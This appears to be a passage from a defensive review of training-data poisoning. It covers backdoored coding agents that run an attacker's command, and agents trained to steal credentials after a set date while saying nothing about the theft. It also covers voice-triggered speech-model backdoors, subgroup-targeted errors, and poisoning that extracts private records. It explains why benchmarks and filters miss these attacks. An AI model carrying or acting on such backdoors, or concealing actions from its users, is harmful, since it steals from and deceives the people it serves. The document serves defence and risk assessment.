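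Each average covers three training runs, and scores varied widely between runs. For the path trigger at 1.7 billion weights, the 32-try scores ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

The poisoned models never produced the attacker's command in response to 300 ordinary requests for commands, at any stage after pretraining. They produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on the rare-string test prompts with the trigger removed. Models trained without poison never produced it, even with a trigger present. These controls show that the poison caused the behaviour.

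The controls are less complete for the path trigger. Its test prompts were requests to set up software, and some mentioned a remote script, so running an outside command was already a fairly natural response. The rare-string tests excluded such requests, so part of the gap between the two triggers may come from the prompts. Hu and colleagues also report no control that kept the set-up requests but replaced the company's path with a neutral one, which would have shown how much of the effect depended on the company's name.

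### Count or percentage

The lowest poison rate at which Hu and colleagues tested the rare-string trigger on the full 100 billion tokens was 0.0005%:

0.000005 × 100,000,000,000 = 500,000 tokens

They spread this over 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in total. The two attacks used almost the same volume of poison, although the first used ten times as many documents.

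The 420,000 tokens reliably produced gibberish in models of up to 13 billion weights, but the 500,000 tokens, with the rare-string trigger and 4 billion weights, led the agent to run the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts over 32 tries, and in 0.07% of single tries. Hu and colleagues recorded no successes in five further runs with only 250 of the short documents. The second attack had to plant a harder behaviour and survive clean training that the first never faced, so the figure of 250 was measured for one simple backdoor and is not a general threshold.

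For the harder behaviour, the same number of poisoned documents produced very different results. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger into datasets of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, one for each model size. Over 32 tries, the finished agents ran the command on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts. The smallest model had the lowest rate despite having the highest share of poison in its data, and the largest model's rate was barely higher. Each figure comes from a single training run, and runs vary a lot, so it seems that nobody yet has a formula for how much poison a backdoor this complex needs.

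Fine-tuning experiments offer better evidence on the same question. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached a chosen year, without mentioning it in their replies. They varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately over 161 runs. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those were nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss but attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

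The clean examples did help keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the backdoor behaviour on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. Adding clean data therefore gave no protection against the attack, though having too little would have exposed it.

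Percentages remain the natural measure of general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion weights with different poison rates and measured how much worse each became at predicting clean text. They found approximately

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε the poison rate by tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both constants change with model size and over the course of training. The poison was of a familiar kind, a trigger followed by random text or by a French translation, but Halder and colleagues did not measure whether the trigger worked.

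Unexpectedly, the exponent a was generally not a whole number. If training has reached the bottom of a smooth valley in the loss, a small push of size ε raises the loss in proportion to ε², so a should be 2. Halder and colleagues prove this and show that rare examples with an outsized influence can produce a fractional exponent.

Suppose a is 1 and poisoning 1% of tokens raises perplexity by 5%. At 0.00016%, the rate in Souly and colleagues' largest model, perplexity would rise by 0.0008%, which is too small to notice, yet the backdoor in that model worked. Halder and colleagues warn that the law may not hold at very small rates, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, a developer who monitors the loss on clean text might notice if someone added a large amount of nonsense to the dataset, but is unlikely to notice a backdoor.

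### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Clean training can weaken a backdoor considerably. Souly and colleagues found that more clean pretraining slowly weakened the switch to German, while examples that directly opposed the planted behaviour worked faster. After training on 100 German questions with English answers, the attack success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo fell below 30%, and longer training on such examples brought it close to zero in Pythia. However, a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted cannot write these examples.

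Standard safety training already discourages some behaviours, such as answering harmful requests. That may explain an earlier result, cited by Souly and colleagues, in which backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly disappeared in later training while gibberish backdoors survived. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for an attack success rate above 90%, but clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted this way.

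In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, by contrast, clean fine-tuning made the backdoor easier to trigger. Straight after pretraining, when the largest model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user, its 32-try score for the path trigger averaged 30.2% across three runs and was only 1.3% in one of them. After fine-tuning, the average was 92.0%, and it changed little in the two later stages. Testing only the base model could have missed the backdoor.

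Reinforcement learning may strengthen a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning substantially reduced attack success in software-engineering agents, but later reinforcement learning could preserve what was left and in some settings increase it. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports an increase in planted behaviour that the model had almost never shown before reinforcement learning began. In those experiments, poisoned examples made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning data.

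A likely reason for these mixed results is that clean training removes a backdoor only to the extent that its weight changes counteract the backdoor. The study of software-engineering agents links a backdoor's survival to its initial strength and to how compatible those weight changes are with it, but does not show that either factor causes survival. When planning, a developer should treat ordinary later training as a possible benefit, not as a safeguard. Deliberately removing a backdoor requires its own methods and tests.

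### Planning for a larger model

A defender can assume that a larger model with a larger dataset is no safer from simple backdoors. The experiments of Souly and colleagues support this directly up to 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens. It is therefore a poor rule to allow a small percentage of unvetted text. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the size used in those experiments. It makes more sense to check whether one person could get a few hundred documents through each source in the inventory, and whether one contributor could supply 50 examples of fine-tuning data.

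Anything beyond those sizes is extrapolation. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets almost 40 times as much text as the largest one in the experiment. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with model size, with no sign of levelling off. But they tested only three sizes, the largest with 4 billion weights, and trained all three on the same amount of text, so the smaller models had far more training per weight. Many developers also add a stage of high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and its effect on backdoors is unknown. No one has shown that pretraining poison can plant behaviour more flexible than a fixed command, such as inserting a different subtle flaw into each program an agent edits.

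A good benchmark score should not change any of these estimates, because benchmark questions, like validation examples, almost never contain the trigger. If a trigger appears by chance in one prompt in a billion, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing it. Pallakonda and colleagues' date trigger would not activate the backdoor in any test run before the chosen year.

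Benchmark scores did not reveal the backdoors. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. In one of the Llama experiments, the poisoned model answered 75 of 100 elementary science questions correctly, against 50 for a model fine-tuned without poison, possibly because the poisoned model's training data were more varied.

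## Assessing harm to people whom a corrupted model serves or judges

A poison rate or an attack success rate describes an attack, but a hospital or a lender also needs to know which people the corrupted model treats worse, in what way, and how many of them there are. For any one kind of error, a rough estimate is:

extra people harmed ≈ N × (e₁ − e₀) × h

Here N is the number of people in the affected group for whom the error is possible, e₁ is how often the corrupted model makes it, e₀ is how often a similar model trained on trusted data makes it, and h is the share of these errors that end in harm. The formula does not depend on whether these people's records were in the training data.

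The last factor varies widely. In *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, one AI-written summary badly misstated the number of trials in a study, but the medical experts who reviewed it did not think this could harm a patient. A wrong dose could be harmful, so each kind of error needs its own estimate.

### Wrong medical advice

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular dataset for training language models, by adding AI-written medical falsehoods. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data led to a "significantly greater risk of medical harm". AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises the paper for patient-safety specialists.

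NYU Langone gives no figure for the increase in harmful answers, and a significant increase can still be small. The result therefore shows that such an attack can work, but not how many patients it would hurt.

The most popular open-source medical benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned, probably because the benchmarks cover medicine broadly and the falsehoods concerned a few topics. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports a similar result from tampering with a model after training. Changing 1.1% of the weights planted false biomedical facts, while performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same.

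Alber and colleagues propose checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The check works with any model and runs on ordinary computers. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. NYU Langone reports no false-positive rate, and without one a hospital can't tell how many correct answers the check would block. The check presumably can't evaluate claims about anything missing from the graph, such as a new treatment.

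### Errors aimed at one group

An attacker can also make a model fail for one kind of person. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes how to carry out such an attack and measure its effect. In the paper, the attacker can only add records to the training set and doesn't know exactly what it contains. The attacker takes realistic examples of the chosen group from a similar dataset, gives them the wrong label and adds them. A flexible model can then learn a wrong rule for that group while keeping the right one for everyone else.

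Jagielski and colleagues compare the poisoned model with one trained on clean data. Target damage is the rise in the error rate within the targeted group, and collateral damage is the rise among everyone else. A well-hidden attack causes a lot of target damage and little collateral damage.

One of their models predicted from demographic data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the training data contained two poisoned records for each genuine record from that group, so the error rate nearly tripled. In related attacks on the same dataset, accuracy for people outside the targeted group fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

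Leaving race out of the data does not prevent this. Another model judged gender from photographs alone, without race or age labels, yet attacks on groups defined by race and age still worked. Accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age band fell from 100% to 60%. However, the largest drop in accuracy for any such group was exactly 40 percentage points at all three attack sizes, which suggests the test set contained only a handful of people from the worst-hit group.

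Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learning methods have no reliable automatic defence. If a method handles each cluster of similar records separately, and the dataset has n records in k clusters, an attacker may need no more than n/k false records. That can be enough to match the number of genuine records in a small cluster, and the algorithm then cannot distinguish the false records from the genuine ones. People can distinguish them, so the researchers suggest using a carefully annotated validation set, though somebody must first think of the group that an attacker might choose.

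*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested a medical version on a collection of 26,684 chest X-rays. The researchers changed some labels from pneumonia to "no finding" in one demographic group at a time. For most groups, the trained model then missed more pneumonia in the targeted group without getting worse overall, and much of the bias persisted on X-rays from two other collections.

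Their experiment also shows how ordinary checks can fail. The researchers altered the validation labels too, so validation would have compared the model with the attacker's own answers. Tests on the two outside collections did not reveal the attack on patients aged 0 to 20, the most vulnerable age group in the original collection, because the outside collections contained no children.

### How one group's errors disappear in the average

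Suppose a model reads the chest X-rays of 10,000 patients, 200 of whom are under 20. In each age group, one patient in five has pneumonia. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Model trained on trusted data | Corrupted model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20, pneumonia missed | 4 of 40 (10%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Under 20, false alarm | 8 of 160 (5%) | 4 of 160 (2.5%) |
| Everyone else, pneumonia missed | 196 of 1,960 (10%) | 196 of 1,960 (10%) |
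| Everyone else, false alarm | 392 of 7,840 (5%) | 392 of 7,840 (5%) |
| Overall accuracy | 94.0% | 93.8% |

The model misses pneumonia seven times as often in young patients, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. The young patients' total error rate rises by 10 points, from 6% to 16%, and they make up 2% of the patients:

0.02 × 10 = 0.2

The group's own accuracy falls from 94% to 84%, but even that drop understates the problem, because the corrupted model also makes fewer false alarms, which partly offsets the large increase in dangerous misses when accuracy is calculated.

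Small groups also make the measurement uncertain. With 28 misses in 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 53% to 83%. A test set a tenth of the size would contain only four young patients with pneumonia, and if the model missed three of them, the interval would run from about 19% to 99%. Collecting extra cases from small groups is more useful than adding patients at random. A reviewer who checks many groups should also expect false alarms. If each of 17 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 58%, so any group that looks bad needs a second test on new cases.

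Some reviewers prefer a single number, such as the equalized odds difference. This is the larger of the gaps between two groups in true-positive rate and false-positive rate. In the example, it is zero for the trusted model and 60 percentage points for the corrupted one, which detects 30% of pneumonia in young patients and 90% in everyone else.

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, designed an attack to widen this gap while roughly preserving overall accuracy. They also proved how far it could go against naive Bayes, a simple classifier that scores each possible outcome y by multiplying probabilities:

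P(y) × P(group | y) × P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | y) × …

The poisoned records always pair one group with the good outcome and the other group with the bad one, and their remaining features are random. As the attacker adds more of these records in the right proportions, the other features become less useful for predicting the outcome, and eventually the classifier decides by group alone. The proof assumes an unlimited number of poisoned records, so it does not establish how much damage a small attack would do.

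A large gap does not prove tampering, because honest data can produce one too.

### Agents that steal from their users

A backdoored agent can harm people while giving them correct answers. Pallakonda and colleagues, for example, trained agents to steal credentials after a chosen date. The attacker in this scenario is the model's publisher, who controls all of its training. The publisher needs no access to the victim's computer, because the victim downloads the model and lets it run commands.

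Once the date arrived, the agents sent off the credentials in at least 99.6% of requests. In more than 95% of those cases they also made the tool call the user wanted, and at standard settings their replies never mentioned the theft. When the researchers showed the original model the same upload in a conversation, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its responses. The poisoned agents had learned not to mention it because the replies in their training examples left it out.

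In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) gave the attacker a server disguised as a search service as well. Their backdoor requires an agent that can read stored details about its user and send web requests. Its triggers are ordinary words that a certain kind of person would use, such as the names of streaming software or "donepezil", a drug for Alzheimer's disease. A carer who asks about the drug could therefore expose details about the patient, who may never have used the agent.

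Across three models, at least 94% of triggered requests led the agent to look up the stored details and contact the attacker's server. Triggers of two or more words went off on at most 0.3% of ordinary requests, and scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 1%. Zhang and Pei calculated that the server could extract about 7.8 of ten personal details in five turns by returning text that led the agent to ask the user for more. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that the user keeps answering.

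The best way to catch both attacks is to check the agent's outgoing actions. Zhang and Pei tested filters that inspect the text an agent retrieves, and these did not stop the theft because the stolen details leave in the request itself. Pallakonda and colleagues instead checked each tool call before it ran, first with a small classifier and then, for suspicious calls, with a language model that read the conversation. This caught every theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. But every theft in the test used the same command, so the method may miss thefts that use other commands.

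### Backdoors that respond to one person's voice

An attacker can also target a single person. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) built speech-recognition models with a backdoor triggered by the sound of the victim's voice. The attacker must control the model's fine-tuning and have about two minutes of the victim's recorded speech, which the researchers supplemented with cloned speech. After that, the attacker needs no access to anything the victim says.

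In the simplest test, the model wrote "I am hacked" in place of the victim's words. With the actress Judi Dench as the target, a version of the Whisper model did this on 90.2% of new recordings of her and on 1.7% of recordings of other people. For four other actors, the success rate was between 49.9% and 67.7%. The backdoor can also affect people who sound like the target. When the target was Naomi Watts, 10.9% of recordings from the 16 speakers with the most similar voices triggered it.

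The researchers also made the model insert an order for a $5,000 bank transfer into the target's transcripts, which they then gave to an agent in a simulated bank. Whisper inserted the order in 93.2% of Dench's recordings, and the four agents tested carried out between 47.9% and 82.3% of the inserted orders. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 45% to 77% of her recordings would have led to a transfer. A subtler version, which reversed the meaning of a sentence by adding or removing "not", worked on 35% of suitable recordings but also made the model noticeably worse at transcribing other people.

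Anyone who reads the transcript can see the added order, but not that the speaker's voice caused it. A test on a thousand other voices could look normal. An organisation can instead transcribe recordings of its own staff, especially those who can authorise payments, with both the downloaded model and the original public version, and compare the results.

### Laboratory effects and documented injuries

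All these attacks were laboratory experiments. Pallakonda and colleagues' agents sent the credentials to a storage address that did not exist, and Zhang and Pei invented their users. There seems to be no well-documented case in which deliberate poisoning of a model's training injured a particular person, cost them money or exposed their private data. The attacks on Tay and Gmail's spam filter happened outside the laboratory, but the known damage was mostly to the services.

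This absence of cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a hospital that discovers a missed pneumonia will record the error but is unlikely to retrain the model to check whether somebody tampered with the labels. Organisations should still weigh poisoning against other threats. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a framework for hospitals, says that malicious instructions hidden in web pages or clinical notes are often a more pressing threat than poisoning for agents and systems that retrieve documents.

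### The comparison a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should ask for the model's error rates, broken down by subgroup and by the consequence of the error, alongside those of a model trained the same way on trusted data. Trusted data are records that, according to the inventory, no outsider could have written or relabelled. The test cases should also be protected from outside changes, and people who had no part in labelling the training data should check the test labels.

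The trusted dataset will often be smaller, which can make a model worse for small groups even without an attack. Training another model on an equally large random sample of the full dataset helps to separate the effect of dataset size from that of poisoning. However, the sample will also contain fewer poisoned records, so a backdoor that needs a minimum number of them may not take hold. Each model needs to be trained several times because chance can decide whether a backdoor takes hold. This is usually too expensive for a large language model, so an earlier release or another developer's model has to serve as a rougher comparison.

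Subgroup tests can miss a backdoor too, so the reviewer should also ask who checks the actions of a deployed agent. For the invented X-ray model, the finding could read:

"Among 40 patients under 20 with pneumonia, the model missed 28, compared with 4 for the model trained on trusted data. If doctors catch half of the 24 extra misses in time, about 12 patients will come to harm. We found no difference for older patients. We have not tested for hidden triggers."

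## Checking whether poisoned data can make a model reveal other people's records

Someone who can add records to a dataset but not read it could use privacy poisoning to learn what other people put there. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that this works against individual records even when the attacker adds data only once and takes no other part in training.

### The privacy game

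Tramèr and colleagues describe the attack as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker:

1. The challenger draws a dataset D, and picks one target record z from a list U of possibilities.
2. The attacker, who has seen neither D nor the challenger's choice, hands over some poisoned records.
3. The challenger trains a model on D, z and the poisoned records together.
4. The attacker queries the model and guesses z.

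The list U determines what the attacker is trying to find out. In membership inference, U has two entries, a particular person's record and "no record". If the attacker knows everything about a person except whether she is married, U contains two versions of her record. For a six-digit secret, U contains a million numbers, and the attacker submits them from most to least likely.

Playing the game with and without step 2 shows how much of the leak the poison causes. A defender can also play the game, using invented records as targets.

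### Why copies of the target do not help

The attacker cannot see whether the target's record is in the dataset, so they need a model whose answers change as much as possible when it is. Tramèr and colleagues call this raising the record's influence. Adding many copies of the record would not work, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the target was in the dataset, and its answers would be the same in both cases.

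A nearest-neighbour classifier illustrates the idea. It stores its training records and labels a new input by a majority vote among the k most similar ones. Suppose k = 3, and an attacker who knows a patient's details and her label, "ill", wants to find out whether her record is in the dataset. The attacker adds three records: two exact copies of her details, one labelled "ill" and the other "healthy", and a very slightly altered copy labelled "healthy". The attacker then asks the classifier to label her details.

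| | Three nearest records | Their labels | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her record is in the dataset | Her own and the two exact copies | ill, ill, healthy | ill |
| Her record is not in the dataset | The two exact copies and the altered one | ill, healthy, healthy | healthy |

The answer reveals with certainty whether her record is there, as long as no other record is as close to hers as the altered copy. Without the poison, the same question might reveal nothing, because if the patients most like her were all ill, the classifier would answer "ill" whether or not her record was there.

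### What poisoning did in 2022

A neural network doesn't take a simple vote, so Tramèr and colleagues approximated the trick by adding copies of the target with a wrong label. They trained each model on about 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, membership inference without poison detected 7% of the targeted images that were in the training data. With eight mislabelled copies of each target, it detected 59%.

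Their results for one photograph of a ship show why. Without poison, the model was at least 99.98% confident that the photograph showed a ship, whether or not it had been trained on that photograph. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, its confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the original was also there, and at most 2.4% if it was not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore revealed that the original had been in the training data.

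Poisoning increased the risk most for the records that had been safest. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to detect without poisoning, the true-positive rate rose from 0.1%, which is no better than guessing, to 43% with four mislabelled copies. Poisoning made little difference to unusual images, which were already easy to detect. A patient whose record resembles most others is therefore not safe from an attacker who targets her.

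The attacker also needed less preparation. Strong membership inference usually requires shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to see how a model behaves with and without the target. With 16 poisoned copies, a single fixed threshold worked nearly as well as 128 shadow models.

Similar poisoning helped reveal a missing detail in a known person's record. In a model trained on census records, the share of women the attack correctly identified as female rose from 1% to 30%, again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than guessing gender from its general correlation with the other answers. This comparison matters for any claimed leak, because a guess based only on population statistics does not show that the model has revealed something about an individual.

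For the language test, the researchers trained small versions of GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with inserted passages that each ended in a random six-digit number. An attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the number without poisoning the data, but only 230 after choosing the text that preceded the number and planting 64 copies of that text followed by zeros. Being able to choose the text is a strong assumption, though it could hold if the attacker designs a form that other people fill in or sends a message that the victim replies to.

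These models are small by today's standards, and little can be inferred from the numbers about a current chatbot. In later studies, researchers have applied the same principle to larger language models and assumed that the attacker knows less.

### Secrets the attacker has never seen

*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the poison is added before the model ever sees the secret. The attacker puts a few dozen harmless-looking sentences into the pretraining data, written in roughly the form they expect the private data to take. If they expect short biographies of users, for example, the poison can be biographies of public figures such as Alexander Hamilton. Somebody later fine-tunes the model on private data in which the secret may appear only once. Because the model has already learned from the poison to memorise details in this kind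 of text, the attacker recovers the secret by prompting the model with text similar to the words that came before the secret.

The full text of *Teach LLMs to Phish* reports that this attack recovered between 10% and 80% of 12-digit secrets, depending on what the attacker knew and how often the model had seen the secrets. The abstract gives 50% as the highest rate. No attack succeeded without poison. A blind guess at a 12-digit number has a one in a trillion chance of being right, so even the lowest of these rates is a serious leak.

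This timing complicates the inventory, because a hospital that fully controls who writes to its own dataset may still be exposed through text that a stranger planted in someone else's pretraining data years earlier. A supplier who deliberately prepares a base model to leak has far more control than that stranger, and the next section covers that case.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who knows the form of the target record but not the secret in it. The record might be a line that gives a named person's Social Security number. The attacker adds about a hundred decoys to the training data, each with the same line and a different random number, and tries to make the model less likely to produce these wrong numbers. The genuine record makes the true number more likely. The true number then becomes much more likely than other numbers in the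 same line, and the model produces it when someone supplies the start of the line.

An attacker who controls the training code can program it to raise the loss on the decoys. This is harder for an attacker who can only add data, because ordinary training lowers the loss on every record. Al Mamun and colleagues therefore start each decoy with a short string of tokens, which they compute on a similar model so that ordinary training on the decoy has roughly the opposite effect on the same line without the string.

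The researchers tested this version on nine language models with between 82 million and 13 billion weights, and counted how many of 100 secrets each model would produce with a probability above 50%. Without poison, the count was at most one. With poison, it ranged from 54 for the smallest model to all 100 for two of the larger ones. The paper's summary gives a figure of up to 86% for this version, which doesn't agree with its table, so the exact success rate is uncertain, but the poison clearly raised it from almost nothing.

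The secrets in the experiment were invented numbers in a fixed sentence, and training passed over the data 20 times, which made memorisation easier than usual. The attacker also needed a model with the same architecture as the victim's. In the version for models that process both images and text, the attacker used 100 decoys for each of 100 targets, making 10,000 records in a dataset of about 200,000. A limit on contributions per person ought to prevent that, but an attacker targeting one person would need only 100 decoys.

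Adding more decoys did not always strengthen the attack. In a test on one nine-digit number, the model's probability of producing it was 9% after 50 decoys and 44% after 100, but 500 or 1,000 decoys weakened the attack. Testing with a very large amount of poison therefore may not cover smaller attacks.

### Extracting what other users contributed

All the attacks described so far need a particular target. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) examines how much an attacker could recover without knowing any of the records. In its scenario, a developer fine-tunes a trustworthy base model on questions and answers from the public. The attacker contributes a few examples and can later read the finished model's replies, but can't see its probabilities and doesn't know which base model the developer used.

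The attacker puts each question they contribute into two training exchanges. In the first, a user asks the question and the reply answers it. In the second, a user asks for a question on a given topic and the reply is that same question. Fine-tuning on these pairs teaches the model to produce questions like those in its training data when given a topic. The attacker then asks for many questions on each of a long list of topics and collects the replies, some of which closely match questions from other contributors.

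In a test on mathematics questions, the developer's dataset had 5,040 unpoisoned examples. With 50 poisoned examples added, the attack on Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, recovered 8.84% of other people's questions almost word for word (about 445), up from 2.38% (about 120). Before fine-tuning, the same base model produced only 0.04% of these questions, so it had not simply learned them earlier.

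This was one of the strongest results. With 50 poisoned examples, Llama-3.1-8B's leak rate rose from 2.31% to 2.79% on the same questions. On a second dataset of mathematics and coding questions, a smaller Qwen model leaked slightly less with poison than without it. The 14-billion-weight model leaked 3.49% with 100 poisoned examples when the attacker could only type prompts into a chat service and the service's own model wrote the replies, compared with 8.44% when the attacker could submit both sides of the exchange.

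The attack recovered a similar share of the data when the dataset was larger. With 100 poisoned examples and the smaller Qwen model, that share stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% as the number of honest examples grew from 2,500 to 10,000. This resembles the finding by Souly and colleagues that simple backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned documents. A steady share also means that the attack exposes more contributors' data as the dataset grows. It recovered about 170 questions at 2,500 examples and about 750 at 10,000.

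Two choices by the developer made a large difference to how much leaked. Allowing ten times as many queries raised the smaller Qwen model's leakage from 6.48% to 19.31%, so limits on automated querying help somewhat. Training the model to predict only the replies, not the users' questions, cut the same 6.48% to 1.70%, close to the 1.19% that leaked without poisoning. This is a simple protection for developers who train on conversations, since people mostly confide things in their own messages, but it does much less for personal details that the replies repeat.

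### What an F1 score of 0.378 means

Furukawa and Oprea also tested whether filters could find 100 poisoned examples mixed with the 5,040 honest ones. The best filter reached an F1 score of 0.378. The F1 score combines precision, which is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall, which is another name for the true-positive rate.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

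For the best filter this is

2 × 0.369 × 0.388 / (0.369 + 0.388) ≈ 0.378

A perfect filter would score 1, while flagging 2% of the examples at random would score about 0.02. The best filter flagged about 103 examples, of which about 38 were poisoned, and missed about 60 other poisoned examples. It wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the clean examples. A language model used to check each example for relevance, safety and privacy found only 4% of the poisoned examples, and several other filters found none.

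Even the best filter might not have protected anyone, because it missed about 60 poisoned examples, and 50 were enough to raise the leak to 8.84%. The test also favored the filter, because the researchers set it to flag 2% of the data, the true share of poison, which real defenders would not know.

The filters checked each example separately for anything odd or unsuitable, so a mathematics question in a mathematics dataset would not stand out. The pattern is visible only when examples are compared, because the reply in one is the question in another. A developer could search for these matches, but an attacker who expected the search could reword either the reply or the question.

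### How far this applies to personal data

Furukawa and Oprea extracted mathematics and coding questions, which are not sensitive. Applying their figures to medical questions or private conversations is an inference, and there are reasons to think the leak would be smaller, or at least less useful to an attacker.

A recovered mathematics question counted as a match if it was at least 80% similar to the original, measured by the number of characters that differ. For coding data, the threshold was 75%. In one coding example, the model reproduced most of a long exercise but changed a search word from "havana" to "haiti". If a model reproduced a patient's note with one wrong word, that word could be the diagnosis or the name.

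An attacker also doesn't have the original dataset to compare replies with. The attack on the mathematics questions drew more than 20,000 replies to recover about 445 real ones, and the researchers could identify those only because they had the training data. Because an invented patient looks much like a real one, the attacker would need a further membership test, or some outside fact to check, before relying on a plausible reply as information about somebody.

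Furukawa and Oprea tested a set of general and financial questions. Poisoning increased the leak for the Llama and Mistral models but not, on most measures, for either Qwen model. The questions were short, averaging 12 tokens, and the base models could already produce similar ones. Many ordinary chatbot questions are like this, and a reply that resembles one is weak evidence that any particular person asked it.

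The results of the experiments with numbers also may not apply to ordinary sentences. A Social Security number has a fixed length, follows predictable words, and is either right or wrong, so an attacker can list the possible values and rank them. An attacker can't make such a list for a sentence like "she told me that her brother had stopped taking his medication", and may not know what words came before it. In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, poisoning helped only if the attacker knew at least the last eight tokens before the secret.

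In free text, a paraphrase that reveals a named person's illness harms that person as much as the original sentence would. Furukawa and Oprea found that matches in meaning were usually more common than near-verbatim ones (9.68% compared with 8.84% in the case above).

The evidence is strong enough to treat identity numbers, card numbers and passwords as at risk in any small fine-tuning dataset that outsiders can write to. Most such datasets don't need them, and removing them before training eliminates the risk. Free text about people is plausibly at risk too, but these experiments don't measure how large that risk is.

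### Facts about a whole group

A model can also reveal facts about the people in a dataset as a whole, such as the share who belong to a certain ethnic group. Researchers call this property inference. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) showed how planted records can make it much easier.

Suppose an income model has 1,000 training records, 100 of them from an attacker who wants to know whether Black people make up 10% or 25% of the honest records. The attacker's records all describe Black people and are labelled "high income". For simplicity, suppose every honest record of a Black person is labelled "low income". The attacker's 100 records outnumber these if the share is 10% (90 records), but not if it is 25% (225 records). The label the model gives to a new record of a Black person therefore reveals the share, much as the nearest-neighbour classifier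 revealed a single patient.

Real data are messier, so Chase and colleagues trained hundreds of shadow models to learn which queries were informative. With 9–10% of the records poisoned, they could tell more than 90% of the time which of two possible shares was correct. They tested this on the shares of people of a given race or gender in census data, and on the share of emails with a negative tone in a spam filter's training set. Random guessing would be right half the time, and attacks without poison did little better in most of their experiments. The attacker saw only the model's labels, not its confidence scores.

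The experiments used simple models and training sets of one or two thousand records. An attacker who supplies a tenth of the data is usually a partner rather than a stranger. The attacker also had to decide only which of two preset values was the true share of records with a given trait, which is easier than estimating an unknown share. But the attack can reveal facts the model was not built to predict. A clinic's partner might learn what share of its patients have a stigmatised condition, and in a small town that could harm them even if nobody identifies a single record. Protections for individual records do little to prevent this, because removing any one patient from the dataset would hardly change the share.

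### When several organisations train together

Hospitals that are not allowed to share records sometimes train a model together through federated learning. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed weights to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back. The records never leave the hospital, but a participant can still attack the others through the shared model.

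Al Mamun and colleagues tested this with ten participants, one of them malicious, and 100 secrets held by the other nine. The malicious participant controlled its own training, so it could raise the loss on decoys directly. In the finished language models, 83–100% of the secrets had a probability above 50%, compared with at most 7% without the attack. For models that read images of medical forms, the attack raised extraction rates from 1–9% to 86–100%. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so the other participants would have seen nothing wrong.

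The training schedule probably accounts for some of this. In the language experiments, the participants trained on their own data ten times in each of 80 rounds, which gave the model many chances to memorise a number. A consortium that makes fewer passes over its data should leak less, though how much less is unknown.

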